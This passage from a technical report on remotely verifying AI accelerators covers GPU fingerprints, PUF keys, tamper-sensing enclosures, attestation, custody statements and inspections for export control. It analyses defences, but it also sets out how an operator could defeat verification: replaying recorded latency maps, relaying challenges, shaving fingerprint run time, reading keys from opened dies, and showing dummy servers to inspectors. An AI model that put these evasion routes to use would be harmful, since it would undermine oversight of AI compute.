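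Simulating the race would still be difficult. The attacker would also have to reproduce how the GPU handles requests that arrive almost together, which depends on circuits that NVIDIA doesn't document. The simulation would have to finish within the time allowed. No one appears to have published an attempt.

As a further defence, Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs and keeping some of them secret until the verifier needs them. If an operator learned to imitate one program, the verifier could switch to another without warning. But the verifier needs an enrolled answer to compare with the GPU's new one, so someone must have run the secret programs on each GPU while it was in trusted hands. This would not work for GPUs that a smuggler already has.

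### Replaying a latency map

A latency map is easy to copy because it is supposed to stay the same. Measuring 32 points in the cache from each of the L40's 142 SMs gives 4,544 numbers, which fit in less than 20 KB. The operator can record them once, add a little random noise and send them from any computer.

Asking for a random selection of points doesn't solve this, because the operator can record the whole map in advance. The map is also highly regular. Alpay and Başaran found that a simple formula with about 800 numbers explains 98% of the variation in 36,352 measured delays. The formula adds an average, a value for each SM, a value for each part of the cache, and a term that depends on both the SM and the part of the cache.

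Alpay and Alpay nevertheless argue that a fingerprint can defeat a relay. They point out that network timing alone remains vulnerable to relays and write that the fingerprint "closes that gap". In their view, a relay machine at an approved site can't reproduce the enrolled GPU's map.

This is true only if that machine runs the measurement honestly on its own GPU. If the machine has a recording of the enrolled GPU's map, it can return that instead. The hashes in the certificate show that nobody has changed the summary since the program made the certificate, but not that the measurements are new. The published formula for the certificate doesn't include a nonce from the verifier.

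The location evidence has a separate weakness. Computers at known places measured the delay to an open network port on the server, not to the GPU itself, and the certificate combined the result with the GPU's map. The port could be in the approved data centre while the map came from a GPU, or a file, somewhere else.

Cloud customers have some protection because they choose which program to run. A dishonest provider would have to recognise the measurement program among the customer's other jobs and replace its results. But Li and Merchant warn that someone who controls the operating system or driver may be able to record and replay a software PUF's responses, and a cloud provider often has that control. The attack is easier under export controls, because the operator runs the program and sends back the answer. Alpay and Alpay describe the certificate as a check for cooperative hosts and say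 it is not tamper-proof.

### How response time limits distance

A fingerprint identifies a GPU but doesn't locate it. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for locating chips through mobile networks, treats fingerprints as complementary to location checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that a basic location check that uses network delay already works with H100s, and that NVIDIA is developing its own. Tee and Happel want to replace the stored key in such a check with a fingerprint, so that a decoy with a copied key couldn't pass.

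With a fingerprint, the verifier also has to allow for the time the GPU spends calculating. If an answer arrives after time *t*, and nobody could calculate it in less than *p*, the responder's distance is at most

*d* = *v* × (*t* − *p*) / 2

where *v* is the speed of the signal. In optical fibre this is about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum.

When the calculation takes almost no time, the server can be located precisely. In the tests by Alpay and Alpay, the measuring computer nearest to the B200's server received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds. At the speed of light in fibre, this placed the server within 79 km of that computer. If the operator could have used a radio link, the safe limit would be about 118 km. Combining measurements from 168 computers gave a location within 44 km of the claimed data centre.

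The result is much less useful when the server is far from the measuring computers. In an earlier test with fewer measuring points, the smallest circle for a server in Bulgaria had a radius of 3,168 km. The timing evidence ruled out nine of 11 candidate sites but could not distinguish Sofia from Reykjavik.

A slow fingerprint creates a different problem, because any uncertainty in *p* becomes uncertainty about distance. The H200 program takes about 2.9 seconds. Suppose an operator makes it run 1% faster, in 2.871 seconds:

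1. The operator has saved 29 milliseconds.
2. A relay can spend 14.5 milliseconds sending the challenge to the GPU and 14.5 milliseconds returning the answer.
3. In fibre, the signal covers 14.5 × 200 = 2,900 km each way.

The answer still arrives when the verifier expects it, so a relay in Singapore could answer for an H200 in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away in a straight line. More measuring points wouldn't help, since each would get the relay's answer at the expected time.

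A 1% saving may not be difficult. Tee and Happel mention optimising the program and overclocking the GPU. The verifier also has to allow for variation in honest running times, which they don't report, and this gives the operator more time. To limit the hidden distance to 100 km in fibre, the verifier would need to know the fastest possible running time to within 1 millisecond, or about 0.03% of the total.

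This is a demanding target. Ivanov and colleagues timed a tightly optimised checksum on an A100, and even its running time had a standard deviation equivalent to 90 km of fibre.

Shortening the fingerprint measurement would help more than adding servers. If it took 29 milliseconds instead of 2.9 seconds, the same 1% saving would hide only 29 km of distance. But a race that short would have about a hundredth as many rounds, and nobody has shown that it could still be used to distinguish two H200s.

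## PUFs that change when someone breaks in

The published evidence doesn't support the claim that tampering always destroys a PUF on the die, so a GPU that can still produce its PUF key may have been broken into. Many descriptions of PUFs nevertheless assume that tampering destroys them. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) summarises the usual argument that invasive attacks are futile because they damage the physical structure so badly that nobody can recover the true response. This argument is closer to the truth for PUFs built into the material around a device.

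### Breaking into a die without losing its PUF

The strongest counterexample is the SRAM PUF that researchers cloned with a focused ion beam. To copy the original chip's response, they must have been able to read it. They then altered another chip until its start-up pattern matched. The altered chip's PUF must have still worked after these drastic physical changes, since it reproduced the original's response. The target was a cheap, common device, and doing the same to a modern GPU would be much harder.

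An attacker may be able to read a chip's secret without touching its PUF. Each time the chip rebuilds its key, it moves the PUF's output along internal wires and holds it in registers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that laboratory probes or lasers might read the secret there. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Helfmeier and colleagues bypassed chips' tamper detection by probing them from the back. Such probing reads live signals, so it works only if the chip keeps running.

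Error correction also hides minor damage. The repetition and BCH scheme described earlier can usually correct about 190 wrong bits out of 1,275, whether heat or a probe caused them. Serious damage to the PUF's cells would destroy the key, but a careful attacker can avoid those cells.

### What a PUF on the die does not measure

An attacker can replace a voltage regulator, solder a wire to the board or swap a memory chip without altering the transistors that an SRAM PUF compares. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, note that an SRAM PUF can't even protect the data bus on its own chip, let alone power regulators and external memory. It also can't detect after a restart whether someone tampered with the rest of the system while the power was off.

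Some changes to the board could affect the PUF slightly. For example, a new component on the power supply might change how fast the voltage rises and so flip a few start-up bits. The fuzzy extractor would correct those bits and return the usual key.

A PUF on the computing die also provides no evidence about a GPU's high-bandwidth memory, which holds the AI model's weights while it runs.

### Coatings and meshes

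A PUF can register an intrusion only if it is in the attacker's way. Tuyls and colleagues proposed an early PUF of this kind in 2006, a coating filled with randomly arranged particles that covers the top of a chip. Sensors under the coating measure its capacitance, which is how much electric charge two nearby conductors store at a given voltage. The particles affect the capacitance differently at each sensor, and the chip derives a key from the pattern. Removing or damaging the coating changes the pattern, so the chip can no longer derive the same key.

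The coating covers only one chip. Immler and colleagues point out that a manufacturer would need specially coated versions of every chip on the board, and that an attacker could still reach the board itself. The design also does not protect against an attack while the chip is running and the key is in use.

Commercial hardware security modules, the sealed devices in which banks and cloud companies keep cryptographic keys, protect a whole circuit board. IBM wraps one of its modules in a flexible plastic envelope printed with fine conducting tracks. A battery-powered circuit monitors the tracks and erases the keys if one breaks. The tracks only detect damage, so the keys have to be stored in memory that the battery also powers.

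Immler and colleagues combined the two ideas by deriving the key from the mesh itself. They developed B-TREPID, an 18.5 × 9 cm envelope that wraps around a device, and then a flat 14 × 14 cm cover made by an ordinary process for flexible circuit boards.

The cover is about 0.25 mm thick. It has two layers of 16 copper electrodes, with tracks and gaps 0.1 mm wide, between two copper shields. Every electrode in one layer crosses every electrode in the other, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 capacitances. Manufacturing variations in the copper make each one slightly different.

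The circuit records the difference in capacitance between pairs of neighbouring electrodes, much as a ring-oscillator PUF compares two rings. This cancels variation shared by the whole cover and leaves 128 values. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) reports a standard deviation of 30 femtofarads for these values and 1.7 femtofarads for the measurement noise (a femtofarad is 10⁻¹⁵ farads). Measuring the whole cover takes 50 milliseconds.

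### From a drilled hole to a lost key

Suppose someone drills a 0.3 mm hole in the cover while the device is off. The hole leads to the loss of the key through the following steps.

1. At enrolment, a controller under the cover measures the 128 values and assigns each to one of 40 intervals.
2. It generates a random secret, encodes it with an error-correcting code, and combines the result with the interval numbers to make helper data.
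3. It uses the secret to encrypt the device's other keys. When the power goes off, the secret disappears.
4. The drill cuts at least one electrode in each layer.
5. The electrode in the transmitting layer belongs to a pair that contributes to 16 values. The one in the receiving layer contributes to eight, one of which is also among the 16. The hole therefore changes at least 16 + 8 − 1 = 23 values.
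6. At the next start, those values fall into the wrong intervals. There are too many errors for the code, so the controller recovers the wrong secret.
7. Decryption fails and the controller raises an alarm. The other keys remain encrypted, and the secret that would unlock them no longer exists.

Immler and colleagues estimate that each value contributes 3.46 bits of min-entropy, so an attacker who knew everything except the 23 changed values would still have to guess about 80 bits. In their tests, drilling often changed more than this minimum of 23 values. One hole moved 47 values out of their intervals, and another moved 127 of the 128.

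These tests show what the PUF contributes by itself. The cover normally checks for broken electrodes before it reads the PUF, but the team had to switch this check off to continue the experiments. Once the device is running, the same sensors keep monitoring the cover and trigger the erasing of secrets from memory if they detect tampering.

A 0.2 mm hole is still certain to break an electrode, but a 0.1 mm hole may miss. Immler and colleagues chose 0.3 mm as their target because it matches industry practice and because an attacker also has to get a tool through the hole to a particular circuit. The longer probes that could do this are thicker. Garb and colleagues accept that lasers can make much smaller holes, which the PUF's error correction can't be expected to catch. They rely on extra thickness and filling material to keep an attacker from using such holes.

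### Tolerating heat without repairing holes

Temperature changes the capacitances too. Garb and colleagues analysed covers between −20 and 60 °C, using a reading at 20 °C as the reference. They measured changes in units of 0.0134 femtofarads, and each of the 40 intervals is 500 units wide. The table follows one hypothetical value that starts in the middle of its interval, at 1,250.

| Cause | Change in units | New value | Intervals moved |
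|---|---|---|---|
| Typical noise | 129 | 1,379 | 0 |
| Temperature, upper end for most values | 700 | 1,950 | 1 |
| Temperature, largest change measured | 1,500 | 2,750 | 3 |
| Drilling, a large change in one test | 4,000 | 5,250 | 8 |

The error-correcting code has to correct enough values that a warm day doesn't lock the owner out of an intact device, but not so many that it also corrects the changes caused by a drilled hole. The 23 values that a hole is certain to change are 18% of the total. Synopsys advertises that its SRAM PUF tolerates an error rate of 25%. That tolerance is an advantage on a die, but a cover with the same tolerance would still produce the key after an attacker drilled through it.

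Selecting only the most stable cells, another remedy for SRAM, also makes a mesh less secure, because an attacker can drill through the less stable parts it ignores without affecting the key.

One better option is to limit how far the code can correct each value. If the code can move a value only to a neighbouring interval, it will correct most changes due to heat but not a jump of eight intervals. It will also fail to correct the rare value that heat has moved by three intervals.

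Garb and colleagues instead use the pattern of changes in the PUF's values to tell drilling from heat. Heat shifts many values slightly, while drilling scrambles whole groups of them. They model heat and drilling as separate noisy channels and design a polar code that corrects the errors from heat but fails on those from drilling. In simulations with a 306-bit secret, an attacker with a drilled cover was still missing about 100 bits.

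Finer intervals would extract more secret bits from the same cover, but they make it harder to tell a drilled cover from a hot one. With a common binary encoding of the interval numbers, the error rates of the two covers are clearly different up to 64 intervals and then converge.

The tested temperature range may also be too narrow. Garb and colleagues cite a commercial security module from HP that treats only temperatures outside −20 to 100 °C as tampering. A cover for that module would have to keep the same key at 100 °C, but their data only go up to 60 °C.

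### Sensing a whole enclosure with radio waves

A mesh has to cover every surface it protects, but two antennas can monitor a much larger space because radio waves fill a metal case and reflect off everything inside. Staat and colleagues sent signals between 2 and 9 GHz from one antenna to the other and recorded how strongly each frequency arrived. A monitor compares each new measurement with one taken in a trusted state and raises an alarm if the difference passes a threshold.

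A robot lowered metal needles through holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm inside. In a working server measuring 45 × 76 × 9 cm, the test used a 1 mm needle at a depth of 40 mm and ran repeatedly for ten days, while changes in workload moved the processor's temperature by more than 20 °C. With the threshold set to give no false alarms, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. A version with radio chips costing less than $5 detected it at 90 to 108 positions.

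Those 117 positions were all in the part of the server that the signal covered well. The robot could reach 170 positions, and covering the rest would need more antennas.

Fans force the same trade-off between false alarms and missed intrusions as heat does in a capacitive cover. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues tested a desktop computer using a 20 MHz radio band, which would be easier to license than 7 GHz. They inserted a 0.3 mm needle to a depth of 20 mm at 250 positions. When they set the threshold with the fan off and then turned the fan on, 83% of measurements from the untouched computer raised an alarm. When they raised the threshold enough to stop the false alarms, they missed 77% of the needle insertions.

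To solve this, they put a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case, each of which a computer can switch between two states, and searched for a setting in which the fan hardly affected the signal. With a narrow band, the fan running and no false alarms, the system then missed 23% of needles. This is much better than before, but an attacker would still succeed almost one time in four. With the full 7 GHz and the fan off, the system missed none.

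The panel also helps against an attacker who transmits a signal to cancel the effect of an intrusion. Such an attacker has to know how the case responds, and secretly changing the reflectors makes that response unpredictable.

These systems produce an alarm rather than a key, so the monitor needs a battery and the device has to treat any loss of power as a possible intrusion. Staat and colleagues think the radio response could serve as a PUF, but nobody could rely on a key from it until someone works out how much of the response an attacker could predict.

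### Sensing a circuit board through its wiring

Another approach measures the impedance of the board's own wiring. Impedance is a circuit's opposition to alternating current, and it varies with frequency and with everything connected to the circuit. A probe touching a wire adds a path for the current, which changes the impedance.

Shaygan Tabar and colleagues describe two examples. Xu and colleagues monitored the lines between a processor and other chips to detect probing. Mosavirik and colleagues measured the network that supplies power to an FPGA and could detect added resistors and even polishing of the chip's package. Both methods detect departures from a known good state, so they provide an alarm, not an attestation key.

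Tamper evidence from the board would fill a gap that an on-die PUF leaves. It would be harder to collect on an accelerator because power swings rapidly during training. A monitor would probably have to measure at start-up or during a planned pause to avoid flagging a training job as an attack.

The table compares the methods for which there are detailed measurements.

| Method | Size tested | Intrusion detected | Changing conditions | Result |
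|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitive cover | 14 × 14 cm, 115 covers | 0.3 mm hole | −20 to 60 °C; most values move by up to 700 units | Key at start-up, alarm while running |
| Radio, 7 GHz band | 45 × 76 × 9 cm server | 1 mm needle at 97–99% of well-covered positions | Ten days of varying workload | Alarm |
| Radio, 20 MHz band with reflectors | 43 × 43 × 20.5 cm desktop | 0.3 mm needle at 77% of positions | Fan running | Alarm |

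### What an enclosure for an accelerator would need

The hardest requirement is probably cooling. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and an enclosure that keeps tools out also tends to keep heat in. The temperature difference across a flat layer is

Δ*T* = *P* × *d* / (*k* × *A*)

where *P* is the heat flow, *d* the thickness, *k* the thermal conductivity and *A* the area. The capacitive cover contains about 0.13 mm of plastic and adhesive, with a conductivity of perhaps 0.2 watts per metre per kelvin. If a manufacturer placed it between 16 cm² of silicon and the cooling plate, the difference would be nearly 500 °C. The GPU would fail long before that. Spread evenly over the whole 14 × 14 cm cover, the same heat would cause a difference of about 40 °C.

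The mesh therefore has to go outside the cooling plate, and the coolant has to cross it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests passing air through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a tool, with radio sensing to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop at the boundary, so no pipe leads from outside to the chip.

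Data has to cross the boundary as well. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 128 over PCIe. Data that leaves the enclosure needs encryption. By the same proposal's estimate, this would take computing power equivalent to 11% of an H100 for the memory traffic, 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for PCIe, so it makes sense to keep the memory inside. The connectors for the other links still interrupt the mesh at the edge of the board. Immler and colleagues designed a vertical barrier within the board to block access from the sides, though their prototype had no connections nearly as fast as NVLink.

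Small enclosures need to be opened for repairs less often than large ones. If each accelerator has a 5% chance of needing repair in a year, the chance that at least one in a sealed rack of 72 will need it is 97.5%. Operators could avoid opening the rack by including spare accelerators and leaving the broken ones inside. This is easier in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's grids of TPUs. However, small enclosures have to fit each product closely, while a large one can use the standard dimensions of a server tray or rack.

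To make a repair, a technician can open a case protected by radio sensing, close it again, and record a new reference measurement. A mesh is harder to reseal. With either design, whoever approves the new measurement has to know that the technician did only the repair. The same problem arises when re-enrolling a PUF that has drifted.

A battery would let sensors work during transport and storage, but it adds a way to fail. Immler and colleagues describe how manufacturers ship battery-backed security modules by priority delivery in insulated boxes with gel packs, because cold or heat could set off the alarm. If the battery runs out, the module loses its keys. An enclosure PUF can be stored without power and still reveal damage the next time it starts.

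A tamper-sensitive PUF can't react to an intrusion while it is off, and reading it may be too slow to stop one while the device is on. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that generating a PUF key could take seconds, compared with milliseconds for an active sensor. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) pairs a PUF with faster detection at run time. An accelerator would probably need the PUF to cover periods without power, and active sensors running on the server's supply instead of a battery for the rest of the time.

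Losing the key must also matter to the GPU's owner. A GPU that can no longer sign a report will fail attestation, but its owner may not care if it still computes. The manufacturer could use the PUF key to encrypt firmware that the GPU needs. But an attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy of that firmware, perhaps from a dishonest employee, could restore every GPU of that model.

### Enclosures for AI chips: proposals and products

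The most detailed plans come from work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing an AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second, simpler processor. This guarantee processor would handle all data going in and out, and could sign statements about how the owner uses the chip. If the enclosure detected tampering, it would erase the signing key. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing large numbers of tiny fuses on it.

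The tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it over a network. This matters when one government's chips contain a mechanism that another government helped to design.

Petrie and colleagues want enclosures that can withstand attacks by determined states, and are confident that some version of the design is feasible. The companion report on technical options is more cautious about today's technology. It identifies four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, that have the highest physical security rating under the American FIPS 140 standard. Nobody has publicly broken these models, but the report says a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. O'Gara and colleagues also list protection against state-level attackers as an open challenge.

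TamperSec develops enclosures specifically for AI hardware. In a LessWrong recruitment post, jonathan h claims that its product prevents "nanometer modifications at AI chips", including those meant to steal model weights or disable governance mechanisms. To do this, an enclosure only has to keep the necessary equipment away from the chip; it doesn't have to sense anything that small. The post gives no test results, and the advertised jobs included designing and building prototypes.

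By late 2026, researchers had built capacitive covers and tested them by drilling into them, and had run radio sensing in ordinary computers. Nobody appears to have published a test of a tamper-detecting enclosure on a working data-centre accelerator. In April 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* still listed such enclosures among proposed solutions.

A less demanding option is to secure the building and rely less on each enclosure. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes combining cheap enclosures with sensors, jamming, guards and unannounced inspections to limit secret communication out of a data centre to a few kilobits per second. It estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% as much as the computers, though this estimate came from three weeks of research. The plan also requires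 access to the site, so it could help two governments that had agreed to inspections but not an export-control authority looking for smuggled GPUs.

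## What a passed attestation shows about physical tampering

A remote verifier never sees the accelerator. It has to infer the device's physical state from the messages it receives, such as a signature, a list of firmware measurements or a fingerprint, and from when they arrive. A message supports a claim about the device's physical state only if nobody could have produced it without an untampered device, so each claim rests on an assumption about what people can do to hardware.

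### From messages to physical claims

Suppose that somebody has tampered with 1% of the GPUs in a fleet, and that an untouched GPU practically always passes attestation. After a pass, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(tampered | pass) = 0.01 × *q* / (0.01 × *q* + 0.99)

where *q* is the probability that a tampered GPU passes. If *q* is 1, the result is still 1%, and the verifier has learned nothing about tampering. If *q* is 0.03, because tampering usually destroys the key, the result falls to about 1 in 3,300.

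Cryptography can't establish *q*. A longer key makes signatures harder to forge, but *q* depends on whether someone with tools and time can alter the device and still have it answer correctly. Average detection rates from tests can also mislead, because an attacker can choose where to tamper. The radio-sensing system described earlier detected needles at nearly all of the well-covered positions in a server, but an attacker who had practised on the same model would choose a position where the needle goes undetected.

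In *Virtual Proofs of Reality and their Physical Implementation* (2015), Rührmair, Martinez-Hurtado and colleagues asked which physical statements one party can prove to another over a digital connection, without secret keys or trusted sensors. One of their protocols proves an object's temperature. The verifier measures a temperature-sensitive strong PUF's responses at many temperatures, keeps the results secret and gives the PUF to the prover. To prove later that the PUF is at 40 °C, the prover must answer the verifier's challenges with the responses recorded at that temperature.

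The proof works only if nobody can predict the PUF's responses and if voltage and ageing hardly affect them. Even then, it covers only the period of the exchange. It shows the PUF's location only if the holder's system is closed, meaning that nothing passes in or out except the digital messages. Rührmair and colleagues give the example of a bank card inside a cash machine. A smuggler's data centre is far from closed, since it has its own network cables and loading bay.

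The same reasoning applies to an accelerator's evidence.

| Conclusion | Physical assumption behind it |
|---|---|
| The enrolled die signed the answer | The key has never left the die |
| The firmware is what the report lists | The root of trust measures it correctly |
| The die is within a certain distance | Nobody else can answer for it |
| The enclosure is intact | Every way in damages the PUF, and the key has never leaked |
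| The board is unaltered | None would be enough, because nothing in current GPU attestation measures the board directly |

### What the verifier would see in five cases

The table below compares four kinds of evidence: a signature from a fused key, a signature from a PUF key on the die, a live fingerprint (which the GPU measures after the verifier sends a new seed), and a signature from a PUF enclosure's key. It covers only the content of the response, not its timing.

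| Case | Fused key | PUF key on the die | Live fingerprint | PUF enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator ships a genuine GPU to another country | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass, if the enclosure travels intact |
| Somebody inserts equipment on a memory or host bus | Pass | Pass | Probably a pass, but apparently untested | Failure if they damaged the enclosure; pass if the bus is outside it |
| Somebody opens the package and reads the key | Pass, from any computer | Pass, from any computer | Failure only if the die stops working | Failure at the next start, unless the enclosure's key has also leaked |
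| A decoy relays the challenge to the genuine die | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Somebody alters a part before enrolment | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The fused key and the PUF key give the same attestation result, because the verifier receives a signature in both cases and can't tell from it how hard the key is to steal.

A live fingerprint helps against an attacker who has copied the key but no longer has a working die. Only the enclosure can make the check fail when someone tampers with the hardware around the die.

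None of the four detects a part altered before enrolment, because enrolment records the altered device as the standard for every later comparison. Even a perfectly unclonable die can contain a hidden circuit, so somebody has to examine the hardware before the first measurement. One way is to scan a finished chip and check that its layout matches the design files, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

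### Which physical attacks the vendors cover

NVIDIA's confidential computing covers basic physical attacks but not sophisticated ones. For basic attacks, Nertney and Mandakolathur say the goal is to ensure that interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory can't leak data or code. An interposer here is a device inserted into a connection, not the layer that wires dies together inside a package. They don't define "sophisticated", but opening the package to read a key presumably qualifies.

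The GPU encrypts its connection to the host with a 256-bit key and a starting value that changes with every message, so identical data encrypts differently each time. Each message also has an authentication tag, a short code that exposes any alteration. Both ends count the messages, so a replayed message fails.

A device on the PCIe link can therefore record the traffic but not read it. A passed attestation is evidence that this protection is available and correctly configured, which may be all a cloud customer needs, but it doesn't rule out extra equipment on the link. Nertney and Mandakolathur also write that hardware vendors give customers ways to detect meaningful modifications made during shipping. That may be true of firmware, but none of the claims in the GPU's attestation result describes the wiring on its board.

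For data in the host's memory, NVIDIA relies on the protection that CPU makers provide. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that Intel considers physical interposers on the memory bus out of scope, and *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) reports that AMD excludes them too. NVIDIA thus aims to protect against attacks on host memory, but the companies whose processors protect that memory don't promise to stop attacks that use interposers. A customer who read only NVIDIA's white paper could easily miss this.

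### Tying the GPU to its host

In 2025, academic work including Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* undermined GPU attestation through the host processor.

A GPU's signature can be valid even if the host that delivers it is untrustworthy. A verifier should therefore treat the GPU and its host as two devices, check the signed evidence from both, and ask for proof that they belong together. If the verifier accepts the host's summary of the GPU's report, the result depends entirely on the host.

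One way to link a GPU to a host is to calculate the GPU's nonce from the verifier's challenge and the host's public key. The GPU's signature then covers the host's identity, and the host can sign the GPU's identity in return. This shows that the two devices exchanged messages, but not that they are in the same server, since messages can travel over a network. The method also fails if someone has stolen the host's signing key.

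The verifier can also record which GPU is in which host at installation. If a GPU later appears with a different host, the change needs an explanation. Somebody has to update the record after every repair, and the record doesn't prove that a GPU is still in its recorded host.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues address a similar problem for CPUs. Their design combines the CPU's evidence with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that records and signs start-up measurements. The chip maker vouches for the CPU and the cloud provider vouches for the TPM. Some of the measurements appear in both sets of evidence, so the verifier can check that they match.

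Rezabek and colleagues implemented this on Intel servers in Google Cloud and proved in a formal model that it resists relay attacks. The proof assumes that the cloud provider certifies only machines it physically protects. They argue that providers have good reason to do so, because providers would lose more reputation and revenue by tampering with a customer's server than they could gain. A GPU would still need its own link to the CPU.

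Apple uses a related approach for Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI models on users' private data. In 2026 it extended the service to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, software attestation depends on at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. A thief who obtained one vendor's key would still lack the other. This protects well against the failure of a single company, but it gives less assurance to a foreign government that distrusts both vendors because they answer to the same state.

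### Relays

No cryptographic check can catch a relay, because the genuine die signs the verifier's new nonce and the signature arrives unchanged.

Whether a relay matters depends on the verifier's purpose. If a cloud customer encrypts data with a key that only the attested GPU can use, the relay can forward the data but can't read it, so it does no more harm than any other router on the path. The customer still doesn't know who has physical access to the GPU. An export-control authority needs to know that, because somebody may have smuggled the GPU.

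Timing can expose a relayed signature but not a decoy with a copied key. A live fingerprint forces the decoy to contact the real die, but the existing program for the H200 is too slow for timing to reveal the relay reliably. Asking for a signature and a fingerprint together doesn't solve the problem, because the decoy can sign with the copied key and relay only the fingerprint.

The other defence is to close the system by cutting every connection through which the machine could reach another one, which someone has to do in person.

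### Evidence has a date

A fresh signature can describe old measurements. Consider one GPU over a working week:

1. On Monday it starts up, measures its firmware and rebuilds its PUF key.
2. On Wednesday somebody connects a probe to its board.
3. On Friday the verifier sends a new nonce, and the GPU signs it with Monday's measurements.

The GPU passes because its response does not depend on what happened on Wednesday. Restarting the GPU before the check would update the firmware measurements and the PUF reading, but neither covers the board.

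More frequent checks help only with changes that the evidence can reveal, and they can miss even those. A one-second check repeated every hour covers 0.03% of the time, so an operator who makes a change after one check and undoes it before the next leaves no trace in the messages.

An enclosure PUF can support a stronger conclusion than any other evidence in the table. Damage to the enclosure is permanent, so the PUF can provide evidence about a much longer period. If a drilled hole always destroys the key, a device that still recovers its key has had an intact enclosure since enrolment, including while the power was off.

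However, the conclusion depends on the key having stayed secret. Suppose a firmware flaw leaks the key to an attacker in March and somebody drills through the enclosure in June. In July the attacker signs with the stolen key, and the verifier accepts the signature even though the enclosure is ruined. Fixing the flaw in April wouldn't have prevented this, since the attacker already had the key. The manufacturer would have had to issue a new key, and somebody would have had to inspect the device first, because a signature from the old key couldn't show that the device was still intact.

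### Signed statements about custody

If nobody can examine the machine, the next best evidence is a signed statement from a party that knows who has it. The essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* covers trusted execution environments (TEEs), the isolated areas that confidential computing relies on. It distinguishes three things people often confuse: isolating a program, measuring its software, and establishing who controls the hardware and protects it from tampering. CPU makers provide the isolation and the measurement.

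Intel has designed a custody statement called a Platform Ownership Endorsement. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, describe its format. It works as follows:

1. An Intel server has an identifier that appears in its attestation evidence.
2. The owner, or someone acting for the owner, signs a statement that the server with this identifier belongs to a named organisation between two dates.
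3. The verifier checks the signature and compares the identifier with the one in the server's evidence.
4. If they match, the relying party learns the owner's name, and should also learn who signed.

The statement is only as reliable as its signer. It identifies an owner but not a building, and it doesn't show whether anyone has opened the server. The relying party has to infer both from what it knows about the owner.

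The format also has no built-in way to revoke a single statement, and Intel's software makes statements valid for five years by default. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out in *Mind the Gap* that a dishonest data-centre operator could remove a server and keep using its valid statement. A server removed one month after signing could keep passing for up to 59 months.

Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. They also recommend a factory reset when a server changes owners, which gives it a new identifier and makes the old statements useless. The reset protects an honest buyer or seller, but someone who has diverted a server has no reason to do one.

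Cloud providers differ in what they sign. According to the essay on TEEs, Amazon's attestation includes Amazon's signature, and Microsoft's certificates show that a virtual machine runs in Azure. When the essay appeared, Google didn't sign a custody statement for its confidential virtual machines on Intel or AMD processors, though it was reportedly working on a way to link these machines to its infrastructure.

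Intel's format covers its CPUs but not GPUs. A similar statement for a GPU could use the individual identifier that NVIDIA's attestation already reports and add the site, the date of the last inspection and the number of a physical seal. These would still be the signer's claims, but they would give an inspector specific details to check.

### Inspection, seals and cameras

An inspector can check for things that no remote message can show, such as an extra wire on the board. But checking labels isn't enough. According to Fortune (2026), US prosecutors allege that people accused of diverting AI servers to China showed inspectors dummy servers with genuine labels, including during a Commerce Department audit.

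Attestation and inspection cover each other's weaknesses here. An empty server can't sign a nonce, so an inspector who challenged it would find out at once. The real servers could have passed a remote check from anywhere, but they couldn't have been in front of the inspector. A good inspection would therefore combine the two:

1. The inspector chooses a server without warning.
2. The inspector disconnects it from the network, blocks radio signals and connects trusted equipment.
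3. The GPU signs a new nonce, and the inspector compares its identity with the enrolment record.
4. The inspector examines the board, the enclosure and the seals.

Disconnecting the server approximates the closed system that Rührmair and colleagues describe. If the GPU answers correctly with no other connection, a distant die can't be answering for it. The visual examination covers the board but could miss a well-hidden change inside a component. A copied key could also fool the signature check, so the inspector might run a live fingerprint as well, which is slow, but that doesn't matter when the GPU is in front of them.

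The Chip Security Act, as Rehman quotes it, allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one possible security mechanism. Rehman objects that operators who know when auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment beforehand, so inspections must be random or at very short notice.

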